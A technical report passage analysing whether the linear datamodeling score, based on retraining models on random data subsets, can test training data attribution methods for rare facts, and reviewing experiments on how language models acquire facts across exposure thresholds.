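# Can retraining on random subsets test data attribution for rare facts?

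## Training data attribution and the random-subset test

Training data attribution estimates how much each document in a model's training data contributed to a given output. Researchers have used it to debug models, find mislabelled or poisoned examples, and choose training data. Another use, with language models, is to try to identify which documents a factual answer came from.

Suppose a model correctly gives the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century botanist, and exactly two of the millions of documents in its training data state that birthplace. An attribution method ranks those two documents highest for this question. Reading them isn't enough to check the ranking, because it shows that they contain the birthplace but not whether the model learned it from them. The model might have guessed from the surname or inferred the answer from pages about the botanist's family. In either case,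 it would have given much the same answer if it had been trained without the two documents.

The *query* is the question and the answer under study. The two documents are its *supporting documents*, and k is the number of them, so k = 2 in the botanist example. A *rare fact* is a fact with one or a few supporting documents.

### Attribution as a prediction about retraining

Many attribution methods, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, describe them, aim to predict how a trained model's behaviour would change if certain data were missing from the training set. The idealised version is leave-one-out retraining: train on everything, train again without one document, and subtract. Write f(S) for the model's output on the query after training on a set S, for instance the log-probability of the right birthplace. The leave-one-out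 effect of a document d in the full training set D is then

f(D) − f(D without d).

An *attribution score* is a method's estimate of d's effect on the query. Training also depends on the random starting weights and batch order, so Bae and colleagues aim to explain the average output over many runs in which these vary.

One retraining per document is hopeless for a language model. The usual methods start from one trained model, or a few, and estimate the effect from there:

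- Influence functions use gradients and the curvature of the training loss to estimate how the output would shift if a document counted very slightly more in training.
- EK-FAC is a compact approximation of that curvature, which makes influence functions affordable for models with billions of parameters.
- TRAK shrinks each example's gradient by random projection and then computes influence as if the network were a simple logistic regression, usually averaging over several trained models.
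- Gradient similarity scores a document by how closely its gradient lines up with the query's gradient (TracIn, the best-known version, adds this up over several checkpoints from the training run).
- BM25, a baseline from search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with rare words counting for more, and ignores the model altogether.

The mathematics behind the gradient methods assumes conditions that large networks don't meet. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) lists the main gaps: the trained parameters are not at a true optimum, the real curvature can't be computed, and random projection discards information. BM25 has no derivation linking it to training. A method's mathematical derivation is therefore weak evidence that its scores are right, and the natural check is to change the training data, retrain,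 and compare the results with the scores.

### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the version of this check that most of the field now uses.

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data. Each keeps a share alpha of the documents, the *inclusion rate*, which is usually one half.
2. Train R models on each subset, identical except for the random seed, and average their R outputs on the query.
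3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the documents in it. The sum serves as the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation, across the M subsets, between the predictions and the averaged outputs.
5. Do the same for every other query, using the same retrained models, and average the correlations.

In symbols, with Q queries, τ for the attribution scores and ρ for Spearman's correlation:

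$$\mathrm{LDS} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \rho\left(\left\{\sum_{d \in S_j} \tau_q(d)\right\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \left\{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f_q(S_j, r)\right\}_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

Spearman's correlation looks only at order. A method that overstates every effect tenfold loses nothing, which is convenient, because attribution scores rarely come in meaningful units. Step 3 carries a stronger assumption, namely that the effect of a group of documents is the sum of their separate effects. Park and colleagues defend it on the ground that nearly all existing methods already make it, either as an axiom or through a first-order approximation. (They also use the letters k and M for two settings of TRAK, unrelated to the k and M above.)

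A toy example with six training documents shows the arithmetic. Documents 1 and 2 state the botanist's birthplace, document 3 is a biography that omits it, document 4 is a history of the town, and documents 5 and 6 are unrelated to both. An attribution method scores the six documents, in order, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each of five random subsets (M = 5) contains three documents (alpha = 1/2), and two models are trained on each subset (R = 2). The output is the probability a model assigns to the correct birthplace.

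| Subset | Documents kept | Summed scores | Predicted rank | Output, seed 1 | Output, seed 2 | Mean output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1 |
| B | 1, 3, 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 3 |
| C | 2, 4, 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| D | 3, 4, 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 5 |
| E | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 4 |

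The two columns of ranks differ by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The squared differences sum to 4, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. If a second query has a correlation of 0.2, the LDS over the two queries is 0.5.

Subsets D and E contain neither supporting document, and their order depends on the seed. Using only the first seed swaps them and raises the correlation to 0.9. Such differences between models trained on the same data with different seeds are called *retraining noise*. A method that finds the right documents does score well in this example. If it gave documents 1 and 2 a score of 5 each and every other document zero, it would reach a correlation of about 0.95, with tied subsets sharing their ranks. However, the fact is not rare here, since a third of the training set states it.

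### Protocols in use

The original protocol is much larger than the toy example. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets at an inclusion rate of one half, trained five models on each, and averaged the results over 2,000 test-set queries. This took 500 retrainings per dataset, for image classifiers and for a BERT model (a small language model) fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. TRAK's correlations were 0.27 on the CIFAR-10 image set, 0.19 on the larger ImageNet and 0.42 on the question-answering task, compared with 0.04, 0.04 and 0.11 for influence functions. A correlation of 0.3 is well below 1 but respectable by the standards of this literature.

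Others have varied the number of retrainings to suit the compute they had. In *dattri*, an open-source library and benchmark for attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained 100 models on random halves of the data in each setting. The first 50 are for attribution methods that need several models, and the last 50 are for computing the LDS. One setting is a tiny language model with 10.7 million parameters, trained on 3,921 samples from Shakespeare. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, used 64 subsets, each half the size of the full data, and trained three seeds on each, for a total of 192 models. Bae and colleagues kept M at 100 and varied R from 5 to 100 depending on the task, which required up to 10,000 retrainings.

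The inclusion rate hardly varies in these protocols, but Park and colleagues tried 0.75 on a two-class image task (cats and dogs). They found that queries that scored high at 0.5 also tended to score high at 0.75. This mildly supports using 0.5, at least for ordinary test images.

The number of seeds matters more, and how much more depends on the task. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared the variance in the output when only the seed changes with the variance in the expected output when the subset changes. For the median query on CIFAR-10, the seed variance was 3.43 times the subset variance. The ratio was 0.19 for BERT on the question-answering task and 0.39 for a GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text. Averaging over R seeds divides the ratio by R, so with five seeds on CIFAR-10 the seed variance is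 still about 0.7 times the subset variance. This noise biases the LDS towards zero however good the attribution method is, and adding subsets does not remove the bias. It is probably part of the reason the scores on CIFAR-10 are modest.

The experimenter also has to choose which output to predict, and a poor choice can give every method a low score. On a diffusion model, Zheng and colleagues got an LDS of 0.31 from one method when the output was the model's training loss, but only 0.006 when it was the squared size of the model's prediction. They tentatively suggest that no sum over training examples approximates the squared size well. If so, a score near zero can come from step 3 of the recipe and be weak evidence about whether the method found the right data. For classifiers, Park and colleagues chose the log-odds of the correct answer, partly because earlier work had found it close to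 additive.

### Why the score became standard

Vary and colleagues describe the LDS as a standard metric for attribution methods, and the alternatives have fairly clear weaknesses. Inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, and Park and colleagues point out that two images can look alike without one having much influence on a model's output for the other. Practical tasks such as spotting mislabelled data give a numerical score, but it depends on the details of the task.

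Leave-one-out retraining measures the right thing directly, but it takes a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues had to train 5,000 models per architecture to get the leave-one-out effects for a training set of just 5,000 handwritten digits. For a small neural network, every method they tried did about as well as chance at predicting the effect of a single removal, though most beat chance on the LDS. Random subsets change half the data at once, so the outputs are likely to change more.

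Fact-tracing benchmarks instead have people or software mark which documents state a fact, then check whether a method ranks those documents first. These labels record a document's content, which may differ from what a model learned from it. The LDS needs no labels because the retrained models provide the ground truth for any query whose output the experimenter can measure. The same set of models can be used for every query and every method, which makes retraining less of a burden, particularly since Deng and colleagues and Vary and colleagues have both published their models for others to reuse.

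Because the score depends only on predictions, a method can also score well without theoretical justification. Zheng and colleagues altered TRAK for diffusion models in a way they call theoretically unjustified, and the LDS on a two-class image set rose from 0.24 to 0.34. Without such a test, there would have been little reason to prefer the altered method. Li and colleagues used the LDS to find which parts of a network carry the most useful gradients for attribution.

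These results are averages over many queries, mostly ordinary test images or passages of text, where the model's output may depend slightly on many training examples. The model's answer about the botanist's birthplace depends on two documents, and each random subset that keeps or drops them also drops half of the other training data. A method could miss both documents and still have a good average LDS because of its scores on the other queries. It is less clear whether the correlation for the botanist query alone would reveal the miss.

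## How much a random subset can reveal about a fact with few sources

Whether the botanist query would reveal the miss depends mainly on how the model's answer changes when supporting documents are left out of training. Half-size subsets show clearly whether a method found a fact's source if there is only one and the model needs it, but they show almost nothing if any one of ten documents would be enough. The calculations below are original to this report except where the text names a source, and each result rests on assumptions that may not hold.

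For simplicity, this section treats each document as entering a subset independently, with probability alpha. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) use the same model in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. The LDS instead fixes the size of each subset, so including one document slightly lowers the chance of including another. In the six-document example above, a subset of three lacks both birthplace documents with probability 0.2, compared with 0.25 under independent inclusion. With thousands of documents, the difference is negligible.

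### One supporting document

Let z be 1 if a subset contains the document and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of z across subsets is the *inclusion variance*, alpha × (1 − alpha). It peaks at 0.25 when alpha is one half, and falls to 0.19 at 0.75, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0099 at 0.99. If the document's presence raises the output by β on average, it adds

β² × alpha × (1 − alpha)

to the variance of the outputs. The formula follows from a decomposition by Saunshi and colleagues, who split the variance into additive contributions from single documents and a remainder from interactions between documents.

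Half-size subsets can therefore reveal the effect of a fact's only source. Suppose the model gives the right birthplace a probability of 0.85 when it has trained on the document and 0.05 when it hasn't. Across half-size subsets, that probability then has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is very large for a probability. Although the document is one among millions, about 50 of every 100 subsets contain it and about 50 lack it, which is an ideal split for comparing the two groups.

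At an inclusion rate of 0.99, the same document produces a standard deviation of only 0.08. On average, one in 100 subsets lacks the document, but there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 does, in which case the retrained models provide no evidence about the document's effect.

Some recent work does use rates this high. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute influence by differentiating through the whole training run, and test the result on subsets that drop a random 1% of the data. The average rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model, trained on instruction data. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the first task and did no better than chance on the second. This is strong evidence that MAGIC predicts the combined effect of removing many examples at once (500 images, for CIFAR-10), but much weaker evidence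 that it predicts the effect of removing any one document, because each document is absent from so few of the subsets.

The single-document calculation can go wrong in two ways. The effect β may be close to zero, since a model may not learn a fact from one document. The data may also contain a paraphrase of the document that nobody counted, in which case k is 2 or more.

### A ceiling on the rank correlation

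The LDS compares ranks, so a large effect on the output does not guarantee a correlation near 1. Suppose that a share p of the subsets lacks the fact, and that every model trained with the fact gives a higher output than every model trained without it. Consider a predictor that outputs 1 if the subset has the fact and 0 if not.

Rescale the ranks of the outputs to run from 0 to 1. They are evenly spread, so their variance is 1/12. The subsets without the fact fill the bottom share p and have a mean rank of p/2. The rest have a mean rank of (1 + p)/2. The gap between the two means is one half, whatever p is. The predictor has variance p(1 − p), and its covariance with the ranks is p(1 − p) times the gap. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

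$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{p(1-p)/2}{\sqrt{1/12}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

Tied predictions share their average rank, which only rescales a two-valued predictor and leaves the correlation unchanged.

For a single-source fact, an inclusion rate of 0.5 gives a p of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.87, while a rate of 0.99 gives a p of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.17. The correlation stays below 1 even with perfect separation because other training data and the random seed determine the order within each group, and the fact's presence doesn't predict that order.

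If the two groups' outputs overlap, the correlation is lower. Let A be the chance that a randomly chosen model with the fact gives a higher output than a randomly chosen model without it. The gap between the mean ranks is A − 1/2, so the correlation is the ceiling multiplied by 2A − 1. With p = 0.5 and A = 0.75, the correlation is 0.43.

The ceiling can also be too low. It applies to predictions based only on whether the fact is present, so a method that also predicts the effects of the other documents can exceed it. If the experimenter records only whether the answer was right or wrong, the outputs have ties too, and the correlation can reach 1. Log-probabilities almost never tie, so the ceiling is a fair guide for the outputs that attribution studies usually record.

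A correlation must also be larger than chance would likely produce. If the scores are unrelated to the outputs, the rank correlation over M subsets varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(M − 1), which is 0.10 for 100 subsets and 0.14 for the 50 that Deng and colleagues use. A correlation of 0.87 over 100 subsets is more than eight standard deviations from zero, so a single query about a single-source fact can be informative without averaging.

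### When any one of several documents is enough

Suppose k documents state the fact and the model learns it from any one of them. A subset lacks the fact only if it lacks all k documents, so p = (1 − alpha)^k, which falls quickly as k grows. The table shows the consequences at an inclusion rate of one half.

| Supporting documents (k) | Subsets without the fact, per 100 | Ceiling, using presence alone | Correlation if all k documents get equal scores | Share of variance the best additive predictor explains |
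|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 67% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 43% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 16% |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 1% |

If ten documents support a fact, an experimenter who trains on 100 random halves of the data has about a 9% chance of drawing even one subset that contains none of them. Almost every retrained model gives the right answer, and the differences between their outputs come from something other than whether the fact was in the subset.

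The fourth column is for a method that has found exactly the right documents. It gives each of the k documents the same score and every other document zero, and the LDS adds up the scores in each subset. The sum ranks a subset with all five documents above a subset with one, but the outputs of models trained on the two don't differ systematically. This mistaken ordering lowers the correlation from 0.30 to 0.09, which is less than the chance spread for 100 subsets. It would take roughly 450 subsets for 0.09 to be two standard deviations above zero, and about 7,000 for the 0.02 at k = 7.

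The last column uses Saunshi and colleagues' theorem that the squared error of the best additive predictor equals the part of the variance that comes from interactions. For a fact that a model can learn from any one of k documents, the additive share of the variance at an inclusion rate of one half is k/(2^k − 1). No choice of scores can avoid this limit, because the LDS always adds them up.

The right scores are also unclear. For any k above 1, removing one supporting document from the full training set doesn't change whether the model learns the fact, so every exact leave-one-out effect is zero. Averaged over half-size subsets, adding a given document raises the chance that the model learns the fact by 0.5 at k = 2, 0.06 at k = 5 and 0.002 at k = 10. A method could therefore estimate either quantity perfectly and still give every supporting document a score close to zero.

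Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) give some experimental evidence in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that adding scores makes predictions less accurate. They trained small transformers on arithmetic problems in which several groups of training examples taught the same step. They then fitted datamodels, which predict the result of training on any given subset of the groups. On a task with eight groups, one non-additive datamodel predicted the results for unseen subsets with a rank correlation of 0.738. When they reduced it to one score per group and added the scores, as the LDS requires, the correlation fell to 0.386.

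However, they designed that task to contain strong interactions. They also tested a more ordinary setting, fine-tuning the language model Qwen2-7B on associations between facts. There, an additive datamodel explained 58% of the variance on held-out subsets and their non-additive one explained 67%. Interactions mattered less in this setting, although the experiment doesn't isolate facts with a few interchangeable sources.

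Saunshi and colleagues also offer a general reason to expect additive predictors to do well. Two random subsets share many documents, so models trained on them should give similar outputs. On a measure of this similarity with a maximum of 1, about 44% of their 1,000 test examples scored above 0.9. But an output that never changes also scores 1, so a high score is weak evidence about the part of the output that does vary. For example, a fact might have five interchangeable sources and an output of 1 when the model has learned it and 0 otherwise. The best additive predictor would then have an error of only 2.6% of the mean squared output, but it would explain only 16% of the variance, which the LDS depends on.

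The any-one-of-k assumption is an extreme case that fits best when one document already brings the output close to its maximum. If each further document instead makes the model a little more confident, the output depends on how many of the documents the subset contains. Adding up scores is then sensible, and a fact with five sources could be quite visible. The assumption also treats the documents as separate units. If the experimenter draws whole files and three of the five documents are in one file, k is effectively 3.

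### When several documents are needed

Suppose instead that the model learns the fact only if the subset contains at least m of the k documents. The share of subsets that teach the fact is then a binomial sum:

$$P(\text{learned}) = \sum_{j=m}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{k-j}$$

With m = 8 and k = 10, a model learns the fact only if its subset includes at least eight of the ten documents. At an inclusion rate of one half, 56 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations (5.5%) meet that condition. The model trained on all the data answers correctly, but about 94 or 95 of the 100 retrained models do not learn the fact. The ceiling is 0.39, and a method that scores the ten documents equally reaches 0.16.

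A high threshold causes the opposite problem from redundancy, because hardly any half-size model learns the fact, whereas nearly every one does when the documents are interchangeable. In both cases, how informative the subsets are depends on how evenly they divide between those that teach the fact and those that don't. If the model needs five of the ten documents, 62% of half-size subsets teach the fact, and equal scores reach a correlation of 0.72. If it needs eight, an inclusion rate of 0.75 would divide the subsets almost evenly, with 53% of them teaching the fact. To tell whether random subsets will be informative, the experimenter would therefore need to know roughly where the threshold is, as well as how many documents support the fact.

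Some answers need documents of different kinds, as in a small example from Heidari and colleagues. Suppose documents 1 and 2 both state the botanist's home town, documents 3 and 4 both state which country the town is in, and the question asks for the country of birth. A model can answer if it has trained on at least one document from each pair. By symmetry, each document deserves a quarter of the credit. Of the six possible subsets of two documents, four contain one document from each pair and let the model answer, and two don't. But the scores add up to one half in every subset, so the prediction is constant and the rank correlation is undefined. The LDS therefore can't evaluate these scores, even though they are exactly right by a standard definition of fair credit, the Shapley value, which averages a document's contribution over all orders of adding the documents.

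Real thresholds are unlikely to be this sharp. With a softer threshold, some models trained on subsets with six or seven documents would partially learn the fact, which spreads the outputs out and gives an additive method more to predict. The threshold may also move when the training set shrinks, though the binomial calculation holds m fixed. Making the same number of passes over half the data takes about half as many training steps, so the model might need more documents to learn the fact. It might need fewer if the fact's share of the data is what matters.

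### A missed document among many others

So far we have assumed that only the fact's own documents systematically affect the output. But each random half drops half of the other pages about botanists, towns and surnames too, which may also change the answer.

Assume that all these effects add up, and that the one supporting document accounts for a share s of the variance in the output. If a method gives this document a score of zero but predicts every other effect perfectly, its prediction differs from the output only by that document's contribution. Its Pearson correlation with the output (computed on values rather than ranks) is therefore √(1 − s), or 0.975 when s = 0.05. A method that finds only the supporting document gets √s, or 0.22. The second method is much more useful to someone who wants to know where the answer came from, but it scores far lower on the random-subset test.

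Real methods don't predict the background perfectly. Suppose a method's prediction of the background has a correlation of 0.4 with the true background. Its overall correlation is 0.39 if it misses the supporting document and 0.45 if it weights the document as well as possible. This difference of 0.06 is smaller than the chance spread of 0.10 for 100 subsets, although two methods scored on the same subsets share some of that chance variation.

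How much this matters depends on s. At an inclusion rate of one half, s = 0.05 means the document shifts the output by a little under half a standard deviation of the background. That effect seems low for an obscure birthplace that the model couldn't otherwise guess. If the document shifts the output by six background standard deviations, s is 0.9 and the score of the method that misses it drops to 0.32. The argument therefore works best for facts the model can partly guess from context, and for outputs such as the total log-probability of a long answer, where much of the variation is unrelated to the fact.

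Ranks limit the damage from a miss, however large the document's effect. Suppose again that every model with the fact gives a higher output than every model without it, and that a method misses all the supporting documents but orders everything else perfectly. Its rank correlation is

1 − 2p(1 − p).

For a single-source fact in half-size subsets, this correlation is 0.5, so an otherwise perfect method clearly fails. It rises to 0.63 for two interchangeable documents and 0.94 for five. At an inclusion rate of 0.99, missing a single source still leaves the correlation at 0.98, because badly misplacing one subset in a hundred has little effect on the other ranks. These are the lowest values such a method can get, since a weaker effect would rearrange the outputs less.

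The additive assumption can fail here too. The supporting document might matter only when a page introducing the botanist is also present. It would then interact with the background, and √(1 − s) would no longer be exact. A method may also misjudge the background and the supporting document for the same reason, such as scoring long documents too highly. It would then make other errors besides missing the supporting document, and these might be easier to see in the overall correlation.

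### Retraining noise

Let λ be the ratio of seed variance to subset variance introduced earlier. Vary and colleagues show that with R seeds per subset

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

for the Pearson correlation. The noise has no connection with the attribution scores, so it adds to the variance of the output but leaves the covariance between scores and output alone.

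The ratio λ can vary widely between queries, and for a rare fact it may be far from the median. Suppose the model learns a single-source fact in a share u of the runs that include its document, and the output is 1 if it has learned the fact and 0 otherwise. Then λ = (1 − u)/(u(1 − alpha)), where alpha is the inclusion rate. At an inclusion rate of one half, λ is 0.5 if u is 0.8, and the correlation measured with five seeds is 95% of the true correlation. If u is 0.2, λ is 8, and the measured correlation falls to 62% of the true value with five seeds and 33% with one.

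Redundancy also raises λ, because it shrinks the variance across subsets without reducing the noise. If the output depends only on whether the fact is present, that variance is about 8 times smaller with five interchangeable documents than with one, and 256 times smaller with ten. A query with a λ of 0.2 at k = 1 would have a λ of 1.7 at k = 5 and 51 at k = 10. With five seeds, the observed correlation at k = 10 would be 30% of a true value that was already close to zero.

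A high inclusion rate has a similar drawback. Under an additive model, moving alpha from 0.5 to 0.99 divides the variance each document contributes by 25, so λ rises 25-fold if the seed noise stays the same. The median of 0.39 that Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2 would become about 10. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so any difference between two models comes from the change in the training set. Their results therefore apply to one particular training run rather than to the average over runs that LDS usually concerns. They also restrict the method to training procedures in which small changes to an example's weight have smooth effects, because otherwise fixing the seed would not make the output predictable.

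The noise formula may not be accurate for rank correlations on a single fact. Vary and colleagues convert between Pearson and rank correlations by assuming that scores and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. Averaged over queries, the conversion was accurate to within 0.006 in the 220 settings they tried. But the outputs for a single-source fact fall into two clusters, one with the fact and one without. A method that scores only the right document can have a Pearson correlation near 1. The conversion would then give a rank correlation near 1, but the true value is 0.87. However, noise too small to mix the clusters doesn't lower the rank correlation of such a method.

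### Averaging over queries

Suppose a published LDS is averaged over 2,000 queries, and 40 of them (2%) concern rare facts. If a method's score on those 40 drops from 0.8 to zero and nothing else changes, the mean falls by 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016.

That is about the size of the uncertainty in the published figures. Park and colleagues give a 95% interval of about ±0.010 for TRAK's score on the question-answering task. Vary and colleagues cite an earlier result of 0.468 ± 0.015 for EK-FAC on GPT-2. The starting value of 0.8 is also generous. If the method had scored 0.3 on the rare facts, as it might on ordinary queries, failing on them completely would lower the mean by only 0.006.

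Dilution disappears if every query is about a rare fact. Averaging also helps because chance errors on separate queries partly cancel. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 retrained models because the average correlation over enough test examples settles quickly, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a single query. With 100 subsets, chance alone would give the average correlation for the 40 rare facts a spread of about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for one query. The true spread is probably somewhat larger, because all 40 facts are tested on the same retrained models, so an unusual training run can affect many of them at once.

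## How language models learn facts: exposure counts and thresholds

The calculations above depend on how a model's output changes with the number of supporting documents in its subset. Training experiments in which researchers know how often the model sees each fact suggest that many facts have a *learning threshold*, a level of exposure or model capacity below which a model hardly learns the fact and above which it soon does. The threshold depends on the model's size and the rest of its training data.

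### Invented biographies in web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained language models on a mixture of web pages and biographies of invented people. Since the people don't exist, the biographies are the only source for the facts in them. Each biography gives a date of birth, a city of birth, a university, a field of study and an employer. Its wording and sentence order change each time it appears in training. To test a fact, they give the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and require the completion to match the correct answer exactly.

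The models follow the design of Pythia, a family of open research models, and have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The main variable is the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens (word fragments) that comes from biographies. The table gives results for a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. Accuracies are averages over three seeds, and exposure counts are approximate.

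| Mixing ratio | Exposures per biography | Accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.35 | 350 | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 400 | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 450 | 58.1% | 3.1 |

Random guessing would score 0.44%, so at ratios up to 0.2 the model has learned essentially nothing about these people. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies jumped more sharply, from near zero at a ratio of 0.3 to about 80% at 0.4. The 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter models also jumped, although the researchers used fewer biographies and much shorter training for them. Model size has a similar effect. At a fixed ratio, models below a certain size learned almost no biographies, while somewhat larger ones scored above 60%.

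More repetition barely helped below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues extended the training of the 70-million-parameter model to 512 billion tokens, which exposed it to each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy stayed near zero, whereas about 450 exposures at a ratio of 0.45 had been enough for 58%. Whether a model learns a fact therefore depends on both the number of exposures and the fact's share of the training data.

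Both exposure count and share of the training data seem to matter, but in different ranges. At ratios above about 0.4, the training needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the ratio, so the model needed a roughly constant number of exposures. Below that, the required training grew much faster as the ratio fell, exponentially or worse.

### Competition for capacity

Gu and colleagues attribute the jumps to competition for limited capacity. To minimise its average prediction loss, a model has to divide its capacity between the biographies and the patterns in web text, using each bit where it reduces the loss most.

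Let φ be how often a particular fact comes up among all the predictions the model has to make. Storing one bit of that fact lowers the average loss by φ. Web text has diminishing returns. If the loss on it falls with capacity c as a constant plus a·c^(−γ), and b is the mixing ratio, then storing the fact is worthwhile only if

$$\varphi > (1-b)\,\frac{a\gamma}{c^{\gamma+1}}$$

All facts with the same frequency cross this threshold together, so accuracy on a uniform set of biographies can jump. As the model grows, the threshold frequency falls in proportion to 1/c^(γ+1). The theory assumes an ideal learner and web text that carries no information about the facts. Neither assumption quite holds for the botanist, whose birthplace a model might partly infer from other pages.

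Without the web text, the theory predicts no jump, because the stored amount rises steadily with capacity. That may be why *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports smooth dilution instead. As the dataset grew, the total amount a full model memorised stayed constant and was split equally among more data points. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a capacity threshold in a toy setting, where recall of capital cities was 8.2% for a transformer with 1,930 parameters and 100% for one with 6,220. It includes no sizes in between, so it can't show how abrupt the change was.

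To test the prediction about frequency, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different rates and together made up 1% of the mixture. For each model size, they went through the groups from most to least frequent and found the first one on which accuracy dropped below 80%. The frequency of that group, the threshold, fell as model size rose, with an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they had predicted from the web-text loss. The experiment is good evidence that a fact's own frequency matters, but it doesn't show how steeply accuracy falls around the 80% point.

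Retraining experiments often use small models to save compute. If the relation holds more widely, the exponent implies that a model ten times smaller needs to see a fact about 14 times as often. A small retrained model might then learn no rare facts from any subset. Its output on the botanist query would vary only with the background data and the seed, so a low correlation would not be evidence that the attribution method had missed the right documents.

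### Learning from half of the data

The capacity theory also suggests removing some of the facts as a remedy. Gu and colleagues kept the mixing ratio at 0.2 and trained models with 410 million parameters on random subsets of the 1.28 million biographies, so the models saw the remaining biographies more often.

| Biographies kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.42% |
| 62.5% | 1.22% |
| 56.25% | 39.81% |
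| 50% | 37.46% |
| 25% | 23.53% |

The accuracies appear to count all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers dropped. If so, the model learned about 93% of the remaining facts in the 25% row and about 70% in the 56.25% row. Keeping half of the biographies similarly helped with real Wikipedia data, where it quadrupled the number of facts learned at a ratio of 0.1.

So removing one fact can help a model learn another. A method that adds up separate scores can represent this only by giving other people's biographies negative scores on the query. Even then the fit is rough, because a sum changes steadily as biographies are removed, whereas accuracy in the experiment barely changed when the first 480,000 were removed and then rose from about 1% to 40% when another 80,000 were removed.

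Random subsets would hardly reveal this competition. If each of the 1.28 million biographies has an even chance of inclusion, the number included has a standard deviation of 566, or 0.04% of the total, so every half-size subset has almost the same amount of competition. The competition may raise or lower the outputs of all the retrained models, but a shift that is the same in every subset does not affect the LDS.

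The shift still affects which facts the retrained models know. A random half of the corpus contains half of the web text and half of the biographies, so each surviving biography makes up twice its previous share. If the web text is plentiful and the training length stays the same, this is close to the 50% row of the table. The models trained on half of the corpus would then know many facts that the model trained on all of it failed to learn.

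A threshold on share also helps with facts that the full model knows, because a half-size subset that keeps half of the supporting documents gives the fact the same share as the full data. In the earlier example, where the model needs eight of ten documents, a half-size subset would then need only four. About 83% of half-size subsets contain at least four, so redundancy is a bigger worry than insufficient exposure.

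This reasoning may fail if the retrained models train for only half as long. Gu and colleagues cite work by Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who found that performance can plateau before a model learns precise facts. A shortened run could end during that plateau, with hardly any facts learned from any subset.

Near a threshold, the seed could also have a large effect on which facts the model learns. The model learns about the same number of facts with each of the three seeds in the first table, but they might be different facts. Suppose that at a ratio of 0.4, the model learns a random 40% of the facts with each seed. By the earlier formula for retraining noise, the seed variance for one single-source fact would be three times the subset variance at an inclusion rate of one half. With five seeds per subset, the measured correlation would be 79% of its true value. If the model learned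 the same facts with every seed, there would be far less noise.

### Whether accuracy creates the jumps

Exact-match scoring alone could produce a jump in accuracy. A model that outputs its most likely answer is correct only once the right answer becomes more probable than every wrong one. The probability of the right birthplace might rise steadily from 0.1% to 30% while accuracy stays at zero, and then a small further rise might make the answer correct. The rise from 0.1% to 30% is large in log-probability, and additive scores might predict it well.

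However, Gu and colleagues found the same kind of transition in validation loss, which is continuous, so accuracy scoring can't be the whole explanation. Their theory also predicts that the loss is flat below the threshold, because an ideal model would spend no capacity on the facts and could only guess. Switching from accuracy to log-probability might therefore help little with a fact far below its threshold. But the validation loss is an average and doesn't show how the log-probability of any one fact changes with exposure.

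### Gains and forgetting after each exposure

An earlier study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), did follow individual facts. The researchers continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, after adding passages about invented entities to the training data. A passage appeared either once or ten times. The ten exposures were 100 training steps apart and were either exact copies or paraphrases.

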